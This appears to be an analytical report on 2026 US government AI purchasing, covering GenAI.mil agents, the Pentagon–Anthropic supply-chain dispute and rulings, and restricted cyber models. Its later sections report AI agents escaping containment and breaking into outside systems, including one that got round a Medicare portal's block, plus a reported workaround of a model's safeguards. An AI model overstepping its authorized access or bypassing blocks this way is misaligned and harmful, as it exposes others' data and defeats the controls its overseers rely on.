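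Users have built agents since March 10, 2026, with a Google tool called Agent Designer. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the tool creates an assistant for it without any programming. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), Google's announcement of the tool, gives examples such as drafting award submissions and breaking a large project into a checklist. An official post quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) described more ambitious agents that carry out multi-step tasks, combine several data sources and can be shared with a team.

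A user who reviewed the platform for DefenseScoop built an agent that wrote a brief every morning on news about personnel recovery, the rescue of isolated or captured people. The agent ran on schedule but couldn't email the brief to anyone, including the user. It could draw on public sources and uploaded files, but not on the department's email or SharePoint, where offices keep shared documents. Colleagues could use the agent only if the user added them one at a time.

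At least in that account, an agent on GenAI.mil was a chatbot with saved instructions, reference documents and perhaps a schedule. It could do several steps of work by itself, but the result stayed inside the portal until a person moved it. It had less autonomy than an agent that can read an inbox, edit shared files and send replies.

The official also complained about the missing API and inbox connection, so most likely meant that users couldn't build connected agents on GenAI.mil. The official's account may instead have lacked Agent Designer, or the official may not have known about it. The first explanation fits better, because Kliger had said in April that "anyone" could use the tool, and the limits the official listed largely match the earlier user's.

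The number of agents is also doubtful. Staff had created just over 103,000 by mid-April, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). "Hundreds of thousands" by May 1 would mean the total had roughly doubled in two weeks, but at the end of June Stanley still said "more than 100,000". The Pentagon may have counted differently in May, but the lower figure has better support.

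Those 103,000 agents had run 1.1 million sessions, an average of about 11 each. Some were presumably in constant use, which would mean that people tried many others a few times and abandoned them. The large number of agents shows that people found them easy to make, but it is much weaker evidence of how much work the department has handed over to them.

More capable agents exist elsewhere in the department. Captain Ryan Hetrick's task force works alongside military units and builds tools with GenAI.mil, Maven and the War Data Platform. MeriTalk reported that an agent Hetrick's team made for the White House's World Cup task force cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. An ordinary user with a GenAI.mil login doesn't have the team's specialists or its access to several platforms, so the team's results aren't typical of what the portal offers.

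### What the 2026 defense authorization act requires

The parity rule isn't the only instruction that the Pentagon has to follow. On December 18, 2025, three weeks before Hegseth signed his memorandum, the annual defense authorization act became law. Courtney identifies several sections that deal with the security and testing of AI:

- Section 1512 gives the department 180 days to write a policy on AI cybersecurity and governance. It has to address threats such as tampering with a model, stealing data through it, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.
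- Section 1513 requires a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI, which builds on the department's existing rules for contractors.
- Section 1533 calls for a team, by June 2026, to develop a department-wide way of assessing models, including standards for performance and procedures for testing.
- Section 1534 requires "sandboxes", which are separate environments where people can try out AI safely.

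These duties make the parity rule harder to meet because a new version may be vulnerable to an attack that its predecessor resisted. If the assessment framework requires full testing of every version, testers must finish within 30 days for the Pentagon to meet its target. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can't waive the act's requirements.

Proper testing also needs data that takes time to prepare. An existing Pentagon manual requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, since a model may do well on questions it has already seen. Courtney points out that the services label and store their data differently, so testers may have to reformat it before they begin.

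The rules the department writes will determine how serious the conflict becomes. The sections that Courtney describes require policies and procedures, but don't set a minimum number of days for testing a model. The Pentagon could decide that a minor update needs only a short check, or that a model for drafting memos needs less testing than one that helps choose targets.

The act could even make the parity rule easier to meet. If section 1533 produces a common standard, one set of test results could serve the whole department, so the Navy could accept tests the Air Force has already done. Courtney argues for a standing certification route of this kind because the Barrier Removal Board deals with obstacles one at a time, and only after they have caused a delay. A common standard would also let cautious buyers compare models on the same performance measures.

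### Whether old models and missing tools reflect choice

Users on secure networks run older models mostly because they can't get newer ones yet. The head of the department ordered vendors' newest models within 30 days, and OpenAI delivered ChatGPT almost two months later than it expected. If users preferred an older version because they trusted it more, we would expect someone to have asked to keep one after a newer model was approved, but the accounts of GenAI.mil contain no such request.

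On GenAI.mil, the missing tools look at least partly like unfinished work. The Pentagon says more features will come with time, and the official who wanted an inbox connection believed there was "a vision to get there". But security officials also decide what a system may connect to, and an agent that can read and send email can leak or destroy more than a chatbot can, so some of the delay in connecting it may be deliberate.

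Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks those of adversaries, has been building agents since April 2026 for roles such as data engineer and network analyst. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that people still check all of the agents' work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). For each task, his staff decide whether an agent can work alone or a person still has to review the result. They intend to give the agents more freedom as the agents prove reliable. Eubank treats this caution about autonomy in high-stakes work as temporary, and he didn't suggest using weaker models.

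A shortage of computing power may soon push the Pentagon towards smaller models anyway. Stanley said in September that the department doesn't have enough capacity, and that it needs models of "the right size and scope and shape" for each job to reduce the cost of running them. A smaller model chosen to save computing power might also be more predictable on a narrow task, but the department would have reason to return to the larger model if capacity became cheap.

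Accreditation is a choice the government makes, though users experience it as a constraint. The government requires months of security work, and accepts older models as a result, mainly to protect its data and networks. The delay gives users no assurance that the old model will misread documents less often than the new one.

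## When the buyer and the developer disagree about use

In early 2026 the Pentagon relied on a single frontier model, Anthropic's Claude, for its classified work. Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits on what the military could do with Claude, and by October the Pentagon said it had stopped using the model. The switch took months of work during a war with Iran, so it is better evidence of what the Pentagon values than a purchase at a nominal price, though the Pentagon's reasons are still in dispute.

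### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and many of their users accessed it through Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, describes how analysts used Maven to find and sort satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential military targets. Officials also used the system to compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

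The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms already contained both of the limits that later caused the dispute, and the department didn't treat them as a security risk. Anthropic told the court that, outside the negotiations over those limits, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. The government did not dispute this.

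The Pentagon had no replacement ready in case it fell out with Anthropic. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* quotes Emil Michael as saying in May that getting a model into classified systems takes much more than putting it on a public cloud.

### The two limits

The negotiations began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause covering "all lawful uses". Hegseth later extended that wording to all of the department's AI contracts in his January memorandum. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a person deciding.

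Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the two limits to Michael in emails between December and March. Constantin (2026) reported on the emails in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* after their release in July. On surveillance, Amodei argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, Anthropic held that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences.

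The weapons argument is about predictability. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not dependable enough for autonomous weapons, and Amodei said the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A buyer who cared mainly about predictability might have asked for Anthropic's test results or run its own tests. The court's statement of facts describes a serious exchange about the issues and several drafts of contract language, but it mentions no Pentagon test of Claude's reliability for this use.

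The Pentagon's objection to letting a company decide was reasonable, because a commander can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on December 4 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. But he was describing an offer to relax the limits in particular cases, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other role in operational decisions.

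Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports linked the complaint to the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. The government did not dispute that Amodei had told the department, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic did not object to the use.

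### The deadline and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses".

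Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would keep its products out of the department. Alternatively, he said he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because the second makes sense only if he still wanted the model.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and other heavy users six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

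Hegseth signed the formal determinations afterwards, on March 3, under two different statutes. He relied on a four-page memorandum, dated the day before, in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That email is hard to reconcile with his warning two days earlier.

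### What happened at civilian agencies

The President's order also covered agencies that had no part in the dispute. The General Services Administration removed Claude from USAi, and the Treasury, the Office of Personnel Management and several others cut off access within days. The Department of Health and Human Services disabled Claude and told staff to look for alternatives. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. None of these agencies needed autonomous weapons, so we can't judge the model from their decisions, which only show that they obeyed the President.

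Judge Rita Lin, in California, suspended the order on March 26 while the lawsuit continued. The administration reportedly complied and let employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. HHS had disabled Claude after the order but by October was planning to buy it without competition.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

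OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. By its published account, OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. Two of these closely resemble the limits Anthropic had refused to drop.

However, the two companies worded their limits differently. OpenAI's limit on weapons applies where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so it adds little to what the Pentagon already had to do. Anthropic wanted to forbid uses that the law might permit. In March, after public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language against intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use its services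 without a separate change to the contract.

Amodei harshly criticized OpenAI's deal in an internal memorandum that later leaked. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes him as calling the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater". He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so he was not neutral.

If OpenAI's description of its classified service is right, the Pentagon switched from a supplier that could not interfere with a running model to one that can change what its service refuses from one day to the next. An official mainly worried about a vendor interfering during a battle should have found OpenAI's arrangement more worrying. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more, but that would mean it objected to the previous supplier rather than the technology.

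### Why the two courts disagreed

Although the two designations involved largely the same facts, they were made under different statutes. Anthropic had to challenge them separately because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive authority to review one of them.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
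| Bad intent | Required | Not required |
| View of the motive | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

#### The California ruling

Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was such an adversary. By the time of her ruling, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic to keep its models sound.

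Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which violates the First Amendment. The record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press, and Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement. She also found that the department had failed to give Anthropic notice or a chance to respond beforehand.

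Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy anything. She wrote that it was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The Pentagon could therefore have stopped using Claude without issuing any designation, and contractors could then have kept Anthropic as a supplier for their other work.

#### The appeals court's reasoning

The D.C. Circuit applied a broader statute, Section 4713, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as accepting that Anthropic had "noble intentions". The majority still held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

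The judges' argument about training goes roughly as follows:

1. A developer shapes a model's behaviour when it trains it, including what the model will refuse to do.
2. Anthropic cannot reach a model after delivery, but it trains every new version.
3. The department needs new versions, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".
4. Anthropic could therefore build its own restrictions into a later model, and that model might refuse a task in the middle of an operation.

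The majority also relied on past events. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the government used as evidence. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it declined to answer, and Anthropic had said that its terms ruled out a military operation under consideration. The department argued that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths, and the court found this concern reasonable. The refusals are weak evidence about Claude Gov, since they came from the commercial model that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using, but the court had to decide only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, not whether it was correct.

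Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could have chosen a less drastic measure. The majority replied that Hegseth was entitled to make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It also found that the lack of advance notice had done no harm, because Anthropic had since put its case to the department and lost.

The argument's step about new versions matters most for cautious buyers. If the Pentagon had been willing to keep a version of Claude it had already tested, Anthropic's future training could not have affected it. The argument works only if the buyer regularly takes new models, as Hegseth's 30-day delivery rule requires. The government defended its decision partly by treating a fixed version as unacceptable, though a buyer who wanted predictability might ask for one.

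The judges also worried about unpredictability in general. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, said there was a concern "that the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the opinion, called the model "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions would also fit ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, and that unpredictability did not lead the Pentagon to buy fewer frontier models.

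#### The dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the same statute more narrowly. The statute lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she concluded that it means deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow. In her view, Congress did not write the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked.

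Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. This seems to describe the bargaining position accurately. A vendor can still refuse a term, but it now risks losing its business with defense contractors as well as the contract under discussion.

The damage to a designated company is narrower than Hegseth's February post suggested. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a Pentagon contracting officer directs it in writing, and the ban covers only work on the affected contract. A missile maker could still use Claude in its unrelated commercial business, but it would have to keep that use separate from the contract work and be able to show that it had.

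### Where the case stands

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. A week later, 17 former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, filed a brief in support. They argued that the department had announced its conclusion before finding reasons for it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

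The administration opposed the request on November 18. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. As of late November, the court had not announced a decision and the two sides had not announced a settlement. The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Claude under section 4713, even though Lin's ruling against the other designation also stands.

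Anthropic's relations with the White House have improved much more than its relations with the Pentagon. Trump met Amodei at the White House twice around the end of September and called him "fantastic". But Michael told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions go beyond the two limits in the court record. Michael may have had in mind Anthropic's general policy, which does restrict work on weapons, but according to the court, Anthropic had offered the Pentagon looser terms.

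### How long the replacement took

Replacing Claude took longer than the six months Hegseth had ordered, which ended in late August. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He did not say what the percentage measured, which could have been users, contracts or software systems.

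On October 5, the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". It gave MeriTalk the same statement, published in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The Pentagon therefore seems to have finished replacing them about five weeks late.

There are reasons to be cautious about that date. Several people told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, for intelligence gathering and in operations against Iran, and that it was part of Maven. Michael had said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". Palantir may have switched the main system while some users kept access to Claude through other parts of it, or the accounts may conflict. When CNBC asked in November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael answered, "Not for sort of war activities", which is less definite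 than the October statement.

Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that models like Claude are "not just plug and play" and can be painful to remove once other systems depend on them. Palantir would have had to rebuild the connections between the model and those systems even for a better model, so the delay doesn't show that Claude was better than its replacements.

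### Whether users preferred the new models

In September, Michael said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. This is the only official comparison of the models. He did not cite a survey or give a number of users, and Vincent, who reported the remark, did not quote any Maven users confirming or disputing it.

Even if he reported the users accurately, the comparison may have been unfair to Claude. Users were comparing newer ChatGPT models with whichever version of Claude they had on Maven. That version may have been old, because the department had spent months removing Anthropic's products and had little reason to install new ones. If so, users might have preferred a newer Claude to it as well. Speed is also weak evidence of accuracy. A fast model helps an analyst who has hundreds of images to sort, but it can also produce mistakes faster than anybody can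 check them.

Others were less enthusiastic than Michael about the switch. The BBC's sources, including former defense officials and contractors, said users considered Claude critical for sorting through large amounts of information. A former senior official recalled "concern with moving beyond Anthropic to OpenAI" when the order came. Two other people told the BBC that some parts of the military had recently adopted OpenAI's tools more widely. This fits Michael's account, but losing Claude could also explain it.

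The official's much faster work with Claude at home is weak evidence for either side, because the missing connections on government systems could explain the difference in speed. Nobody has published a test in which the same analysts did the same classified work with each model, so we can't say whether the department's work got better or worse.

### Three explanations for the Pentagon's choice

Claude Gov was a frontier model that refused fewer requests than the commercial version. The Pentagon was therefore choosing between suppliers of powerful models, and any explanation for its choice has to account for that.

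#### The Pentagon gave up capability for control

Hegseth praised Claude's capabilities three days before he ordered its removal. His threat to use the Defense Production Act and Michael's continued negotiations suggest that both men would have preferred to keep Claude on their own terms. Users kept working with it through a war and past the deadline. All this is consistent with the Pentagon believing that it would lose something by removing Claude, but doing so anyway because it would not let a supplier have what Hegseth called "veto power".

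The court's statement of facts does not show that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance of Americans or wanted Claude to run an autonomous weapon. If it had no immediate plans for either, it accepted months of disruption to keep those options open. It had also worked under the same limits for about two years, so it could evidently do a great deal within them.

The Pentagon has released no comparison, so we don't know how much capability it gave up, if any. Any capability it did give up was in exchange for fewer restrictions on use, whereas a buyer of a conservative tier would accept a weaker model to get more consistent behaviour. One supplier had warned the Pentagon that the technology was not yet reliable enough for one kind of work, and the Pentagon chose suppliers that had raised no such objection.

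#### The Pentagon gave up nothing because its other suppliers were as good

A buyer who expects several companies to offer models of roughly equal quality has little reason to accept one company's special conditions. Hegseth made a version of this argument when he told Amodei that he had many other vendors. Michael's remarks in September also support it, and he is right that the leading model changes often.

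This is more convincing for September than for February. When Hegseth issued his ultimatum, ChatGPT was not yet cleared for top-secret work, and the department still had to connect and test any replacement. Even an equally good model was of limited use to analysts who couldn't log in to it. The Pentagon may have expected to catch up within months, and by Michael's account it did.

If the models were equally good, the Pentagon replaced one frontier product with others of the same kind and gave up neither power nor predictability. In that case, we learn only that it didn't want to accept Anthropic's conditions. We can't tell whether it would buy a weaker but much more dependable model, because nobody offered one as a replacement.

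#### Politics decided

Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" when he banned it, and Hegseth accused it of putting "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives". Lin found the government wanted to make a public example of the company. She also thought it plausible, based on the record, that officials would have quietly made a deal after punishing it.

The appeals court disagreed about the motive, holding that the department acted because Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. This account fits the timing of the ultimatum, which Hegseth tied explicitly to that term, and explains why the Pentagon would choose another supplier.

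The contract dispute probably explains why Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business, but it doesn't explain why the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, or why Hegseth forbade a contractor from using it in work unrelated to the military. Politics explains much of that severity. Neither motive depends on how the model behaved at work, and to the extent that politics drove the Pentagon's choice, that choice is not evidence about AI.

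#### What the ruling means for a more restrained model

The dispute may still affect whether developers ever offer a conservative tier to the Pentagon. According to the Mondaq analysis, ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual restrictions can count as "manipulation" if they risk denying the government a function. The former officials warned that no company can promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

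A developer can reduce this legal risk by letting the buyer control the agent's restraints. If a company sold the Pentagon an agent that stopped for approval before every irreversible step, and a commander could turn that setting off, the department would have difficulty arguing that the company was denying it anything. If the company instead built the same behaviour into the model and refused to remove it, the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply, even if the Pentagon had once asked for that behaviour.

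## Who gets the restricted cyber models, and what the 2026 break-ins changed

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to release their strongest models with different safeguards for different users. Most people get a version that declines dangerous cybersecurity requests, while vetted organizations, including some government agencies, can get one that carries them out. Claude Gov already refused fewer requests than commercial Claude, but largely so that analysts could work with classified documents. With the newer arrangement, developers are trying to keep dangerous cyber capabilities from most of their customers.

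Agencies could now ask for a more or less restricted version of the same model, which they could rarely do before. That same summer, developers' own agents entered outside systems without permission, which gave buyers a new reason to consider how much freedom to give an agent.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and argued that the model's ability to attack computer systems made it too dangerous for general release. The company gave around 40 organizations access, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). They got it through Project Glasswing, a programme mainly for finding and fixing security flaws.

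In June Anthropic released the next model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted groups with some of its cybersecurity safeguards removed (Nextgov, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026), and Claude Fable 5 went to the public. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*, Fable is the same underlying model with added classifiers that redirect potentially dangerous requests to a less capable model.

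Fable is therefore weaker than Mythos in one area and about as strong elsewhere. An office drafting reports with it might never notice the difference, but a team testing its own network for weaknesses probably would.

OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refuses to write exploits, while participants in the company's Daybreak programme were to get looser safeguards.

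Restricting cyber capabilities to vetted users only works if the safeguards hold and those users keep their access to themselves. Unauthorized users reached Mythos through an outside contractor in spring 2026, according to an OECD incident summary, *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). In June, an Amazon report claimed that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed that this gave the public the capabilities reserved for Mythos, but trained a new filter that it says blocks the workaround more than 99% of the time.

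### Which agencies got Mythos

The National Security Agency (NSA) is a Defense Department agency that collects foreign communications and helps protect government networks. Two sources told Axios in April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, and one said the model's use was spreading within the department. By June the NSA was using the newer Mythos 5, Nextgov reported.

| Government body | Reported access | Reported use |
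|---|---|---|
| NSA | Mythos Preview by April, later Mythos 5 | Testing internal networks, and possibly offensive operations |
| Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | By April | Testing the model |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | None in April, access by July | Scanning government code for flaws |
| The NSA's British counterparts | By April, through the UK's AI Security Institute | Not specified |

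CISA was an obvious candidate because it helps defend civilian government networks, but Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic had left it out of the first group given access to the model. By July, CISA was using Mythos to audit government code, according to Stanciuc's *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code* (2026). Both accounts rest on unnamed sources.

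The NSA's best-documented use of Mythos was red-teaming, in which authorized testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Senator Mark Warner said the agency's director had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. But an official later told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood and the work was a test of internal networks. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports both accounts.

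The Financial Times reported that the NSA was also using Mythos for offensive operations, and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to customize the model and guide its use. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* notes that it was unclear whether the engineers were helping with live hacking or whether anyone had used Mythos in an active campaign. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon's platform partners had permitted some offensive cyber operations since at least January, so this use may not have required a new exception.

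The White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give access to about 70 more companies, the Wall Street Journal reported. Officials were concerned about security, but they also feared that Anthropic had too little computing power to serve more users without leaving less for the government, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

### Why agencies wanted a model from a blacklisted company

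All this began within weeks of the Pentagon designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. While the Pentagon's lawyers argued in court that using Anthropic's products endangered national security, a Pentagon agency was using the company's most powerful model.

Part of the explanation is that the government was not a single buyer. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing how to deploy the model across the government. The next day, Dario Amodei met White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and sources expected later talks to focus on departments other than the Pentagon. Some officials wanted the dispute to end so they could use the tools. These divisions don't explain the NSA, though, because it answers to the defense secretary.

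The difference in the work is a better explanation. An official could sincerely consider Anthropic too risky for targeting but acceptable for finding software flaws. The Pentagon argued that Claude might refuse a task during a military operation and get people killed, but if Mythos refuses to examine a piece of code, a security team loses some time and tries another tool. This explanation is weaker if the NSA was using Mythos offensively, because a refusal could also disrupt a hacking operation.

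The simplest explanation for the NSA's use of Mythos is that the model was very good at the job. Even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded to Axios that its tools could help national security. The NSA used Mythos even though this undermined its own department's case in court, so its decision is better evidence that agencies choose models for their capability than a civilian agency's purchase of Claude for $1.

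The NSA may not want an equally free agent for work outside red-team exercises. In those exercises, people approve the attack in advance, and an agent that finds an unexpected way in has done what they wanted, but the same behaviour would be alarming in a personnel office.

### How the NSA lost access in June

On June 12 the government banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic could not check nationality at scale, so it shut off both models for everyone. A week later, some NSA analysts learned they would lose Mythos 5. The official who corrected Warner's account said the agency's red teams had lost access because their authority to use the model came through Project Glasswing. Other parts of the NSA may have kept earlier versions under separate arrangements.

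The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might cut off a model when the military needed it, but this cutoff followed a government order over a suspected weakness in Fable, the public version. An agency that values continuity would want a copy that keeps working during such disputes, as Claude Gov does once Anthropic delivers it.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* dates the partial return of Mythos 5 to June 26 and the end of all controls to June 30. About 100 organizations regained access on June 26, and Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* notes that they included government agencies. The Commerce Department did not explain how it chose the organizations, according to GovCon Wire.

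The administration therefore brought back the version with fewer safeguards first, for users it had approved, and made the public wait for the version with more. It seems to have trusted its vetting of users more than the model's safeguards.

The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI complied but said it did not want government reviews of access to become the long-term default.

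### The break-ins

Developers disclosed several incidents in which their agents entered outside systems without permission. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped containment during a security test and triggered a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for storing and sharing AI models, according to a Reuters report reproduced by Rep. Ted Lieu's office in *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also disclosed incidents, and that Meta became the third major developer to do so in early August. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. In September, Australia revealed that an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, in June. The agent reached non-public files, but OpenAI found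 no evidence that it had accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### The case for safer agents and the case for weaker ones

The Medicare incident should worry ordinary agencies most, because the agent was researching medical spending, the kind of task a civil servant could easily give it. The Hugging Face and Meta incidents, by contrast, began in security tests. When the Medicare portal refused to provide some information, the agent found a way around the block. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Agencies rely on such blocks to keep their staff out of files they have no right to see, and an agent that bypasses them could expose those files.

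Detection was also slow. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, almost two months after it happened, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The Australian government had not noticed it. If neither the developer nor the target reliably catches such behaviour as it happens, a buyer has good reason to pay for an agent that is less likely to attempt it.

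A less capable agent might have made the same attempt on the portal and failed, which is an argument for using weaker agents. If an agent can reach sensitive systems but its task requires no hacking skill, an agency would lose little by choosing a model without that skill. Fable partly fits this description, since Anthropic reduced its cybersecurity abilities and left the others alone.

But a weak agent can still overstep, for example by deleting the wrong file or sending a confidential document to the wrong person. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra stayed within its authorized scope far more reliably than the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol. If that holds elsewhere, a buyer who responded to the break-ins by returning to the previous model would get a less capable agent that was more likely to overstep.

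A worried agency could still buy the strongest model on the market and reduce its autonomy or improve its reliability. It could give the agent fewer permissions, require approval before the agent contacts a new system, or ask the vendor for test results on whether the agent stays within scope.

Some buyers may also have seen no reason to change their purchases. The Medicare agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so an agency could reasonably expect the commercial product to behave better. Australia was the target rather than the customer, so the portal would have been just as exposed if all its agencies had refused to buy AI agents.

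A government that fears other people's agents needs better cyber defense, which may increase its demand for models like Mythos that are unusually good at finding software flaws. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that AI had cut the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. He concluded that governments need to find flaws before others do, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

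### Washington's response

Before the Hugging Face incident, the US administration had begun to take more interest in testing. In early May it was considering requiring the Pentagon to safety-test the models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Such a rule could have given safer vendors an advantage, depending on what the tests measured.

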